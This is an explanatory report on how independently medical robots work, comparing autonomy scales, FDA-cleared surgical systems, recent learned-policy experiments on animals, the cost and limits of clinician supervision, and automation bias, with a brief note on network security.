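# Medical robots as assistants or independent workers, and how security bears on the choice

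## Kinds of medical robot and degrees of independence

A medical robot is a machine with sensors and motors that does physical work in patient care or in support of it. Medical robots range from surgical arms that a doctor steers from a console to carts that take blood samples to the laboratory. They vary in how much they do without a person in charge, and a hospital that buys one has to decide how independently it should work. Many depend on software and a network connection, so the hospital has to consider the risk of hacking as well as malfunction.

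### The main kinds

In 1993, AESOP became the first surgical robot cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medical devices may be sold in the country. It was a voice-controlled arm that held the endoscope, the camera that surgeons pass into the body. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) trace the development of surgical robots from AESOP to machines that cut bone by themselves.

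The best-known robot on that line is the da Vinci, which Intuitive Surgical introduced in 2000. The surgeon sits at a console, sees the inside of the patient in three dimensions and moves a set of controls. Beside the patient stands a cart with three or four jointed arms, and the instruments on those arms copy the surgeon's hand movements. This is teleoperation, in which a human steers every movement of the robot from a console, nearby or far away. The software may scale the hand movements or filter out tremor, but it does not start any movement itself. Such devices are still commonly called robots, although the FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a web page for patients and clinicians, describes such a device as "not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control.

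Other surgical robots carry out a step planned beforehand. Before a knee replacement, the software of Think Surgical's TSolution One uses a CT scan to plan the procedure around the patient's anatomy. The surgeon reviews the plan, then watches the cutting tool and a monitor while the robot mills the bone. Procept BioRobotics' AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a jet of water after the team has mapped the tissue to remove. Both robots have supervised autonomy, which means that they carry out a task themselves while a clinician watches and can stop them or take over. Stryker's Mako does similar work on knees and hips, but the surgeon does the cutting and the robot guides the surgeon's hand with forces the surgeon can feel.

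Outside the operating room, robots transport supplies and handle medicines. HCA Florida JFK Hospital uses robots from Relay Robotics to carry specimens, medicines and equipment, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*. In September 2026, NEURA Robotics launched a robot that moves empty beds. Pharmacy robots mostly stay in one room, where they pick, count or package medicines. This work is often independent operation, meaning that the robot carries out a task with no clinician watching, though one may be on call.

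Humanoids are the newest medical robots and are still being tested. *Zorgprofessional wordt trainer van humanoïde robot*, a 2026 Dutch article in ICT&health about care workers as robot trainers, describes humanoids pushing medicine carts, helping staff lift patients and making night rounds. They can be trained by imitation, with a person steering the robot remotely while sensors record its movements, joint angles and the force it applies. Videos of people at work are cheaper to collect, but they leave out a patient's weight, a fragile hip or a slippery floor. The article describes humanoids as still fragile in unstructured surroundings, which include most hospital wards.

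A robot's shape does not determine how independent it is. The 1.2-metre robot in AFP's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026), which is being tested in an Italian hospital, can stand in for a doctor who is elsewhere, bring a patient a bottle of water or guide a patient to treatment. The same machine may therefore need a human to control every movement in one task and need little human attention in another.

### Six levels of autonomy

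A level of autonomy is a grade, from none to full, for how much a robot decides and does without a human. Self-driving cars already had such a scale in 2017, when Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed one for medicine in *Medical robotics*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*. Lee and colleagues later used international standards and surgeons' comments to adapt the medical scale to surgery, and called their version Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR).

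| Level | Yang and colleagues: what the robot does | A medical example | LASR: what changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the user's commands | A teleoperated surgical arm | Surgery with no robot at all |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or supports a movement while the human keeps continuous control | A surgical arm that keeps the tool inside limits set in software | Includes teleoperation; the surgeon controls every movement |
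| 2, task autonomy | Does one specific task that a human starts | The surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go and the robot sews it | The actions are preprogrammed and the surgeon supplies the settings |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates strategies; a human selects or approves one | A powered artificial leg that senses the wearer's intention and adjusts | The robot proposes plans for this patient, then executes the one the surgeon accepts |
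| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" that operates under a senior surgeon | The robot picks the best plan and, once a surgeon approves it, could finish without help |
| 5, full autonomy | Needs no human | A robot surgeon that performs whole operations, which was science fiction in 2017 | The robot needs no prior approval and handles every complication |

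Levels 1 and 2 differ in who controls the robot's movement. At Level 1 the surgeon has continuous control, and at Level 2 the surgeon starts the task, monitors it and intervenes as needed. From Level 3 upward, the levels depend mostly on who devises the plan and who chooses it. The scale therefore measures control of movement at the lower levels and mostly planning at the higher ones, and people who agree on what a machine does can still assign it different levels.

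Yang and colleagues classify teleoperation as Level 0. So do Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (2021), who place most commercial surgical robots at that level. LASR puts the same machines at Level 1. Only the definition changed between 2021 and 2024, but a reader who sees both figures might think the field had moved up a level.

The grades for bone milling vary more. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One at Level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* (2026) puts robotic milling at Level 4, together with laser eye surgery. In the laser procedure, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. Level 4 looks too high on LASR's wording, because a robot at that level has to choose the plan itself and update it during the operation. Attanasio and colleagues distinguish automatic systems,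 which behave predictably and cope only with small changes in their surroundings, from autonomous ones, which can make a new plan when conditions change a lot. By that test, a laser running a programmed sequence is automatic, even if people do little while it runs.

Even the names of the levels vary between versions of the scale. In *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, Nagy and Haidegger (2022) present a version that calls Level 3 "supervised autonomy", although a clinician can supervise a Level 2 robot just as closely.

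### What the FDA has cleared

Lee and colleagues searched FDA databases for surgical robots with decisions between January 2015 and December 2023. They screened 37,981 records and identified 49 distinct robots. Of these, 42 (86%) were at Level 1, four (8%) at Level 2, three (6%) at Level 3, and none at Level 4 or 5. Fifteen of the 49 had their first clearance before 2015 and were included because the FDA had since cleared new capabilities for them.

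The Level 3 robots do quite narrow jobs. The TSolution One was first cleared in 2015, and the other two were first cleared in 2011. Of those two, the iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy and positions the needle guide, and the ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplants. No new Level 3 design appeared in the eight years to the end of 2023, and growth in autonomy during that time came from Level 2 robots.

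Level 2 is a mixed group that includes the AquaBeam, the TMINI, the CorPath GRX and the Senhance. The TMINI is a handheld tool for knee surgery that corrects for movements of the surgeon's hand. A doctor drives the CorPath GRX by joystick to guide instruments through blood vessels, but it can also make a set of movements automatically. The Senhance is a system for keyhole surgery with automated camera control. LASR grades each robot by the most independent thing it can do, so the Senhance counts as Level 2 even though the surgeon still steers the instruments. Its grade is therefore a poor guide to how independently it works during most of an operation.

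Whether a robot used machine learning was separate from its level of autonomy. The FDA documents mentioned machine learning for only two of the 49 robots, the Senhance and a positioning arm called Cirq, where it helped with tasks such as lining up the patient with earlier scans, moving the camera and measuring distances. Makers of three more robots advertised it on their websites, but the FDA summaries for those robots did not include it. Clinical test data accompanied 19 of the 49 robots: all three at Level 3, three of the four at Level 2, and 13 of the 42 at Level 1.

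The review's headline figure has limits. One researcher did the screening. The review counts designs, so a system that thousands of surgeons use weighs the same as one that hardly anybody has bought. It leaves out robots that deliver radiation or focused ultrasound without an incision, and robots that carry medicines or push beds were outside its scope. The figure therefore applies to US surgical robots up to 2023 and can't be generalized to all medical robots.

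No later count that grades robots by autonomy seems to exist. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a 2026 review, relies on Lee and colleagues for its statement that no Level 4 or 5 device has reached clinical use, so the evidence for that statement ends in December 2023. Information about the years since is scattered across company announcements and the trade press.

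Many new medical robots are controlled by surgeons. MedTech Dive, a trade outlet, reported that CMR Surgical won US authorization for its Versius robot in October 2024 and later received clearance for a successor, Versius Plus, to remove gallbladders. The Versius converts the surgeon's movements into smaller ones. Medtronic's Hugo, which also has a surgeon's console, got its first US clearance in December 2025, according to MedTech Dive, and Medtronic (2026) later announced another clearance for general surgery. Johnson & Johnson received US marketing authorization in July 2026 for the Ottava, a system built into the operating table, according to Reuters' *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026). Revolve Surgical's new table-mounted arm works under the surgeon's direct control, according to MassRobotics' *Revolve Surgical wins FDA clearance for surgical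 robot*.

There are also some signs of movement toward more independence. According to a company announcement on the site Surgical Robotics Technology, Moon Surgical's ScoPilot software steers the camera by following the surgeon's instruments, and the FDA has cleared a plan under which the company can release updated versions. The site's own list, *FDA Approved Surgical Robots*, last updated in June 2025, includes the HYDROS, a waterjet robot with AI-driven treatment planning from the makers of the AquaBeam. The list gives no levels, but if the HYDROS software proposes a plan for the surgeon to accept or revise, that would raise the robot from Level 2 to Level 3 under LASR's definitions.

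The boldest claims of autonomy are about knee surgery robots. Zimmer Biomet (2025) reported that the FDA had cleared a "semi-autonomous" knee robot in March 2025 and that a clinical study of a "fully autonomous" version had begun that July. The robot came from Monogram, a company Zimmer Biomet was acquiring. In 2026 Zimmer Biomet's *Three Things You Won’t Want to Miss* described the version in trials as "surgeon-guided fully autonomous". MedTech Dive reported a planned launch in late 2027 or early 2028. A surgeon-guided robot is not fully autonomous under LASR's definition, which requires the machine to select and carry out a plan without prior approval. The company probably uses "fully autonomous" to describe only the cutting.

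### Four questions behind "assistant or independent"

A robot's independence can vary in several ways at once, so more precise wording alone would not fix these grades. Calling a robot an assistant or an independent worker suggests a single scale. *The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review of surgical robotics and training, holds that a description of autonomy must name the function as well as the level. An international technical report on medical electrical equipment, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, had already split autonomy into four functions, which Nagy and Haidegger list: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result.

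A hospital can reduce this to four questions: who sets the robot's goal, who makes the movements, who watches, and who can stop it? Setting the goal includes both generating options and selecting one. Stopping is a separate question because the person watching may not be able to stop the robot. A technician may be following it on a screen two floors away with no way to halt it, while a visitor who hasn't noticed it can stop it by stepping into its path.

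A robot's LASR level also doesn't show whether a surgeon must watch it, because the surgeon may supervise at any level, including Level 5. The TSolution One and the AquaBeam get different grades because of who drafts the plan, but the surgeon must watch and be ready to intervene while either one cuts. The difference between Level 2 and Level 3 therefore doesn't show whether the surgeon could leave the room.

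A nurse sets the goal for a robot that carries blood samples to the laboratory by loading it and choosing a destination. The robot makes all the movements, steers around people and beds, and may travel with no clinician watching. Anyone in the corridor can probably stop it by blocking its way, or by pressing a button if the maker has provided one. The six levels fit this robot badly, because it needs no human while it drives, which suggests the top of the scale, but makes no medical decisions, which keeps it out of Level 4. A breakdown usually means only that the sample arrives late or somebody draws another. A cart can also knock over a frail patient or arrive with the wrong drug, but most failures leave time to correct them, and a delivery robot that stops is nearly always harmless.

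When a surgeon removes a prostate with the da Vinci robot, the surgeon sets the goal, makes the movements, watches, and can stop. The robot has little or no independence. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) says of surgical robots generally that surgeons keep the main authority over planning, decisions during the operation and emergency takeover. Yet an instrument that moves a few millimetres wrong can open an artery, and stopping the arms does not end the danger, because the patient is still under anaesthetic with an unfinished operation. The FDA has received reports of injuries and deaths related to devices of this type. Most of the reports it receives concern malfunctions, such as broken components or image trouble, and generally involve no injury, and the agency warns that a report alone seldom proves that the device was the cause. The reports do show that equipment can fail even when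 a surgeon controls it, since every movement passes through software and motors before it reaches the patient.

A robot's independence and the stakes of its task therefore vary separately. Lee and colleagues note that risk depends on the procedure and that the levels in their own scale do not capture all of it. Yang and colleagues warned that Level 3 could mean very different things for a robot that helps at home and one that performs surgery. A rule that required more supervision at each higher level would assign a nurse to watch the sample cart but add no supervision for the da Vinci.

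### Safety and security

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm caused by faults, errors and accidents. Security is protection against people who deliberately disrupt, alter or spy on a system. A robot's level of autonomy determines neither. Yang and colleagues named cybersecurity and privacy as major issues, but neither their autonomy levels nor LASR measures them.

A robot can be safe but insecure. Suppose a delivery robot moves at walking pace, stops whenever its scanner detects a person, and has a backup brake. It has run for a year without hurting anybody. It also accepts orders from any computer on the hospital's wireless network without a password. The robot is safe in the ordinary sense, because faults and accidents are unlikely to cause harm. But a stranger on the network could send medicine to the wrong floor or watch patients through the robot's camera, and testing the brakes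 would not reveal this weakness.

A robot can also be secure but unsafe, for instance a surgical arm with a well-protected connection and a joint that slips. Engineers can't test for safety and security in the same way. Tests can estimate how often a worn part will fail, but an intruder can pick the moment when a failure would do the most damage. Security also affects safety wherever an intruder can reach the parts that prevent accidents. If the stranger on the network could raise the delivery robot's speed limit or switch off its scanner, its year without an injury would no longer be good evidence that it is safe.

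## The case for robots that work on their own

The argument for giving medical robots more independence is that hospitals lack staff, and robots can do some of the work as well as staff can. But a clinician who has to watch a robot all the time loses the hours the robot was supposed to save, so hospitals should give up some supervision. The argument depends on all of these claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

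### The shortage of staff

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that predict a US shortage of about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030. It attributes the rising demand for operations to an ageing population and wider access to care, and links the shortage to longer hours and burnout. In UC San Diego's 2026 press release *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, Michael Yip, a robotics engineer at the university, says that remotely operated and autonomous humanoids could bring critical operations to places with hardly any surgeons, where patients would otherwise go without them.

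The figure of 20,000 is a forecast for one specialty in one country, and the people quoting it build surgical robots. It leaves out nurses and porters, the staff whose time a robot saves when it carries supplies or pushes beds. A hospital can also respond to a shortage by training more people or moving tasks between professions, so the shortage is a reason to use robots only where they are quicker or cheaper.

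Robots may also fail to reach the hospitals that most need them. Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026) point out in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* that purchase prices, proprietary supplies, maintenance contracts and training have largely confined robotic surgery to well-resourced centres. Yip, a co-author, proposes a cheaper and smaller machine. A conventional surgical robot weighs about 1,800 pounds and often needs a refitted operating room, while the humanoid his team used weighs 60 pounds. But he and his co-authors concede that humanoids may be cheap partly because they haven't gone through the same regulatory and liability process as surgical robots, and the price could rise once they do.

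### From programmed stitches to learned surgery

Engineers have already shown that a robot can do delicate work on soft tissue under supervision. In 2022 the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), from Axel Krieger's group at Johns Hopkins University, sewed two ends of bowel together in keyhole surgery on a live pig, as New Atlas reported. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that STAR's engineers wrote out the stages of the task by hand. The robot used an endoscope with 3D and near-infrared imaging and relied on markers on the tissue to plan its stitches.

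*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, reports that early experiments of this kind matched or beat experts on precision and consistency. The reviewers think the question is now where autonomy is useful rather than whether it is. In 2022, *A systematic review of robotic surgery*, by Han, Davids and colleagues, still called automated surgical systems "conceptual", though it noted that several groups had built supervised ones. A robot that needs markers and hand-written stages can be hard to use on the next operation even if it sews very well.

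Krieger's group and colleagues at Stanford then tried a learned policy, a neural network trained on human demonstrations to turn camera images, and often joint positions, into movements. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used one for part of a gallbladder removal in *SRT-H*, published in *Science Robotics* that July. SRT-H, short for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, controlled a research version of the da Vinci on organs from dead pigs. It closed off and cut the duct that carries the gallbladder's bile and the artery that supplies the gallbladder, which has to be done before a surgeon can remove the organ.

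SRT-H has two layers. Every three seconds, the upper network takes in the five latest images from the endoscope and produces a written instruction for the next task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also produces a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself, and a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The flag determines which of the two instructions goes to the lower network. The lower network combines this instruction with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the instruments, and generates roughly the next two seconds of movement.

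The split addresses the way small chances of failure add up over a long procedure if each task depends on the one before. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) gives this as a main obstacle to autonomous surgery. The designers therefore aimed for a robot that makes fewer small mistakes and can recover from those it does make. Because the instructions are in ordinary language, a person can also correct the robot by speaking to it.

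The training data came from 34 pig gallbladders. Hansen and colleagues, who include several of SRT-H's designers, count more than 18,000 demonstrations in about 20 hours of recording, while the DeepLearning.AI article gives slightly lower totals. Two research assistants without clinical jobs steered the robot after a surgical resident trained them. They repeated each task many times on the same organ, using clips that didn't lock and scissors that didn't fully close, and made the real clip or cut only at the end. They also recorded recoveries, deliberately putting an instrument in a bad position and then showing how to continue.

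Hansen and colleagues divide the work into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then places three clips on the left tube and cuts it, returning to a home position after each clip and after the cut. It repeats these steps on the right tube. This makes one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight return movements.

SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders it had not encountered in training, or 136 tasks in a row. According to ZME Science, it corrected itself about six times per procedure. In one case the clip applier had gone around both tubes, and the upper network redirected it to one. The robot also coped when the researchers moved its starting position or added a blood-like dye. In *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, Healthcare in Europe's reprint of the university's announcement, Krieger calls this proof that robots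 can perform complex surgical procedures autonomously.

SRT-H was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though it moved its instruments less and more smoothly. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the researchers compared them using modified instruments that made the motions without clipping or cutting, so that the robot and the surgeon could use the same organs. The comparison therefore measured how well each one moved, but couldn't show whose clips would have leaked.

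Humans also did more than the abstract's phrase "without human intervention" suggests. The robot stopped automatically so that people could load a new clip or change a tool, which is normally a nurse's job. Somebody must dissect the tissue and expose the two tubes before clipping can begin, and humans did this when preparing the training data. They also excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. A surgeon can't turn away a patient with such anatomy, and clipping the wrong tube seems most likely when the tubes cross.

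A dead organ doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing, and according to ZME Science, the instrument cameras were too bulky for the ports used in keyhole surgery. John McGrath, who chairs NHS England's robotics steering committee, called the results impressive but said clinical use was years away. Eight successes are also too few to show that failures are rare. SRT-H does show that a robot can learn a sequence of surgical tasks from demonstrations and fix some of its own errors, which STAR, with its hand-written stages, had not shown.

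### Tests in living animals

Later experiments have tested learned policies on living animals, usually for an assistant's work. A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong trained policies in simulation and tested them on a live animal in 2025. The robot held tissue aside, picked up gauze and placed clips. In its announcement, the university describes such systems as "AI co-pilots". In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026), a robot grasped and stretched the bowel of a live pig while a human controlled the other instrument.

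A Korean team went furthest in September 2026, with a robot that removed the appendix of live rabbits, including making the cut with an electrically heated instrument (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*). The researchers trained a policy on 849 demonstrations on four rabbits, recorded by sensors clipped to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held tools. They then ran the policy on four other rabbits, and it completed three of the operations. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints halted the robot before the policy had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits in the second group survived the week of observation.

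The surgeon again did much of the work, placing the instruments, handing over control and pressing a key to indicate the phase of the operation. The team had built a network to recognise the phase from video, but its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time. The policy had control for 34, 17 and 15 seconds in the three successful operations, a total of about 66 seconds. Yee and colleagues, several of whom work for a robotics company, explicitly do not claim full autonomy. Their robot could carry out the movements in a living body, but it could not reliably identify the phase of the operation without the surgeon.

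Their preliminary tests also show that a robot can copy a surgeon's recorded movements more closely and still become less safe, which is a reason for caution about what "as well as people" means. In a simulator, they compared 31 designs and counted how often the robot strained the opening through which an instrument enters the body. When they let training change more of the network that processes the images, the policy copied the demonstrations more closely, but the share of runs in which the robot strained the opening rose from 6% to 69%.

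No robot running a learned policy seems to have cut tissue in a patient so far. The robots that do cut patients without a surgeon moving the tool, such as the AquaBeam and the bone mills, follow a plan that a doctor has already approved. They are good evidence that some steps don't need a human hand, but those are steps that engineers can specify before the operation starts.

### Humanoids with a surgeon at the controls

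The most publicised robot surgery of 2026 was teleoperated, so it is weaker evidence for independence than it may look. In July, a team at UC San Diego reported in *Nature* that humanoid robots had removed the gallbladders of two live pigs. The robot was a Unitree G1, a general-purpose humanoid with no surgical equipment of its own, so the team built adapters to let it hold instruments made for human hands. A senior surgeon steered it from a console throughout, and the commands travelled over a network, so the robot's security matters as well as its precision.

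Before the operations, Liang and colleagues had people do two standard training exercises by hand, with the humanoid, and with a da Vinci. In one exercise, 18 participants moved rubber rings between pegs. In the other, 13 people with surgical training moved pegs across a board.

| Average result | By hand | Humanoid | da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings: time in seconds | 64 | 75 | 43 |
| Rings: weighted errors (lower is better) | 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
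| Pegs: time in seconds | 878 | 560 | 118 |
| Pegs: combined score out of 100 | 70 | 85 | 98 |

The humanoid made fewer errors than manual work in both exercises. But manual work averaged 878 seconds on the peg exercise, which normally has a limit of 300 seconds. This suggests that many participants struggled with the jointed hand-held instruments after about five minutes of practice. The da Vinci is a more useful comparison, and the humanoid took almost five times as long as the da Vinci to move the pegs.

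It was also less accurate. When the team commanded straight lines, the instrument tip strayed by 1.3 mm on average, close to the 1 mm or so of clinical robots. On circles it was off by 10.4 mm. The robot's movements lagged about 156 milliseconds behind the surgeon's, just above the 150 researchers consider desirable. In the press release, one of the surgeons calls the humanoid "just as precise" as a conventional surgical robot, which doesn't fit these measurements.

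The surgeon spent 56 minutes 15 seconds at the controls in the first operation and 31 minutes 59 seconds in the second. The team had to position or recalibrate the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second, and the motors sometimes overheated. Neither operation switched to conventional surgery, although the second involved a small bile spill and some bleeding, which the surgeon controlled. The clips had to be placed manually because no clip applier fitted the robot. The four staff who filled in a questionnaire rated the system's readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5.

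The operations did not save staff. A surgeon made every movement, a second clinician assisted at the table, and engineers helped with the setup. According to Liang and colleagues, a second humanoid held the camera and pulled tissue aside only for a short interval in the first case, although the press release describes one of the two operations as the work of a "robot-robot team". That interval matters most to the shortage because it was the only time a robot stood in for the assistant, and even then a human may have been steering it. The study still shows that a small, general-purpose robot can handle surgical tools in a living body. Liang and colleagues expect the interruptions to become rarer, as they did with earlier surgical robots.

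### What watching costs

The next claim is that supervision uses up the time saved. No experiment described so far measured this, but SRT-H's speed allows an estimate. If a surgeon needs 10 minutes to clip and cut, the robot would need about 14, so a surgeon who watched throughout would spend about four minutes more than if they did the work themselves. To break even, the surgeon would have to be free for about 29% of the robot's running time (1 − 1/1.41). In practice the share would have to be higher, because a surgeon can't use a few free seconds between two clips to treat another patient.

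A surgeon who watched two such robots at once would spend about seven minutes on each procedure, a saving of 30%. This assumes that one person can follow two operations and notice trouble in either, and human attention is limited. Even if the robots were sped up to match the surgeon, a surgeon who watched one full time would save no time.

The claim fails, however, when the supervisor has to be there anyway. In a keyhole operation the surgeon already watches the screen, so supervising a robot that holds the camera takes little extra effort, and the colleague who used to hold it can do something else. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* names camera work and exposing tissue as natural places to begin, because automating them relieves routine work without replacing the surgeon's judgement. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical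 Assistance* reports a robot that controlled the view through complete operations on living subjects. Users rated the views better and their workload lower than with a human assistant. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) judges help from a robot that handles the thread while a surgeon sews to be feasible and clinically meaningful.

So a hospital can save staff time in the operating room without reducing the surgeon's supervision. But the time saved is that of assistants and nurses, so a shortage of lead surgeons would remain. The original claim is much stronger outside the operating room, because a porter who walks beside a delivery robot to supervise it saves no time over carrying the samples.

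A hospital that finds continuous supervision too expensive still has to ask which part of it to drop, and what an unnoticed error would do to the patient. With SRT-H, the robot already stops for new clips and tools, so a surgeon could check the position of the clips at those stops and approve each of the two cuts without following every movement in between. Nobody appears to have tested whether such checks catch the errors that continuous watching would. A vessel could also tear between stops, so someone able to deal with bleeding would still have to be close by.

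### Augmented dexterity and foundation models

Researchers disagree about whether close supervision is permanent or temporary. In 2024, roboticist Ken Goldberg and Gary Guthart of Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci robot, argued for "augmented dexterity". The robot performs parts of an operation to improve on the surgeon's skill, while the surgeon supervises closely and can take over. Most of the animal experiments fit this description, including those whose designers speak of autonomy.

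UC San Diego's *The Robot Will See You Now* summarises a July 2025 *Science Robotics* article in which Yip presents foundation models as the way to autonomous surgery. Developers train these large networks on broad data, then adapt them to particular tasks. Yip argues that today's surgical robots can't supply enough training data, because collecting it takes too much skilled labour and money and raises privacy problems. Factories and laboratories, meanwhile, are producing large amounts of data with humanoid robots. If surgical robots had similar arms and hands, they could use models trained on that data.

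Both sides have commercial interests. Intuitive sells robots that surgeons operate, and Yip co-founded a robotics company and runs a consultancy. In the short term, the two sides would probably recommend similar purchases. Yip would first have humanoids hold an ultrasound probe or an endoscope and pass instruments, all with a surgeon present, and he concedes that the larger benefits will not come "anytime in the near future".

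The dispute is about whether skills learned elsewhere carry over to soft, wet, moving tissue, and the early results are poor. In *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026), two general-purpose robot models, π0 and π0.5, finished between 45% and 55% of trials on two sets of surgical tasks. On one set, π0.5 reached its target every time but completed the whole sequence in 55% of trials. Adding the paper's own method raised π0.5's success to 60% on one set and 80% on the other. Yee and colleagues tested GR00T-H, a foundation model built for medical robots. Even after further training on their rabbit data, it never closed its instrument on tissue in their simulator, while their own smaller policy completed the approach in 81% of runs. The comparison was not quite even, because the smaller policy was told the phase of the operation.

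The Korean results also weaken Yip's claim that surgical data must stay scarce. Sensors on ordinary instruments collected 135 minutes of usable demonstrations in one session, without a surgical robot. If many hospitals did the same, developers might not need the factory data. Privacy would remain a problem because the recordings include video from inside patients.

Another finding from the same rabbits slightly supports Yip's argument. The researchers compared a policy first trained on dead tissue with one trained only on live recordings. The earlier training made almost no difference when they used the full set of live recordings, but it cut the error in predicted movements by about 14% when they used only a quarter of them. Yip also describes a situation where live data are scarce, although a factory differs from an operating room far more than a dead rabbit differs from a live one.

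## What a supervising clinician can notice and stop

Having a clinician watch a robot is worthwhile only if the clinician can prevent harm the robot would otherwise cause. Even without an attacker, that takes five steps. The clinician has to see the error, understand it, decide to intervene, and act, and then the robot has to carry out the command. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power).

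### From seeing an error to stopping it

A surgeon at a console can see the inside of the patient very well but has a poor view of the rest of the room. According to *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, surgeons immersed in the console can lose track of the operating table, the robot's arms and the team, and the arms often clash as a result. Colleagues at the bedside can warn the surgeon, but the robot leaves them with less to do, so their attention may drift too.

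Understanding an error takes more than seeing it. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a UK government publication on automated vehicles, divides awareness into perceiving the surroundings, comprehending the situation and predicting what will happen next. A surgeon who sees a clip applier drift to the left needs to predict where the clip will go, because the drift matters only if the clip will end up on the wrong tube.

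People may also see a problem and choose to wait. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), volunteers supervised a mobile robot as it explored. Novices stepped in at obvious signs, such as the robot stopping, while experts gave it more time and intervened when they noticed inefficiency or failure. One participant left the robot stuck against a wall for 10 to 20 seconds because it sometimes freed itself. Waiting is sensible when a mobile robot is stuck against a wall, but a stuck surgical instrument may be pulling on tissue.

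A supervising clinician can stop the robot or take over its task, but taking over is slower. Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues (2026) warn in *When seconds matter*, a review of emergencies in robotic surgery, that the docked arms and the surgeon's distance from the patient can delay life-saving treatment.

Finally, the robot may not respond to a stop command. If its software has frozen, a stop button that works through that software will fail. The hospital therefore needs an independent stop, one that does not rely on software or a network that may be faulty. A switch that cuts power to the motors is one example, provided brakes then hold the arm still.

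### How far the robot moves first

The distance a robot moves before it stops is its speed multiplied by the total delay across all five steps. An instrument moving at 10 mm per second with a 2-second delay travels 20 mm. This calculation assumes a constant speed and an instant halt. A heavy machine would also need room to brake.

Some medical robots move faster than that. In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026) tested a robot that steers a guidewire through the arteries toward the brain, and let its AI advance the wire at up to 40 mm per second. At that speed, the wire would travel 80 mm during a 2-second delay. Delays can also be longer than 2 seconds. *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2020) gives a typical range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for drivers to retake control of an automated car when nothing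 is urgent. A surgeon who is already watching the screen should be faster than most of them, but even in 1.9 seconds the 10 mm-per-second instrument would travel 19 mm.

The delay before a clinician stops the robot matters most when it cuts, drills or moves a sharp instrument near an artery, a nerve or the bowel, where the margin may be a couple of millimetres. With a 2-second delay, the instrument could move no faster than 1 mm per second if an error is to stay within 2 mm. At normal speeds the robot needs its own limits on position and force, because the human is too slow to be the main safeguard. Such limits can work well. *RoboAssist* (2026) tested a humanoid surgical assistant and found that a software monitor raised the rate of successful protective responses from 40% to 100% in areas the robot's cameras could not see.

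The distance matters much less when a robot holds a camera or picks up gauze with free space around it. A delivery robot travelling at one metre per second covers two metres in two seconds, so it has to brake for people by itself even when someone is watching. Some errors have little to do with distance. A clip on the wrong tube does harm when it closes, however slowly the robot approached, so the surgeon has to catch that error beforehand.

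### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook its errors. Much of the medical evidence comes from people reading images with suggestions from an AI system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with such suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports that accuracy was roughly 80% when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among the very experienced.

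Those figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a small study that did include unaided reading. Ten readers assessed mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The final analysis covered 60 cases. In the 14 where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

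Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked at those cases slightly less, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That drop seems too small to explain so many missed cancers. Some readers may have looked at the suspicious area and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. If so, telling a supervisor to watch more closely would not solve the problem. The readers handled the AI's false alarms better, correctly clearing more of the wrongly flagged cases than they had without the AI. For a robot's supervisor, the equivalent of a missed cancer is a mistake the robot makes without raising an alarm.

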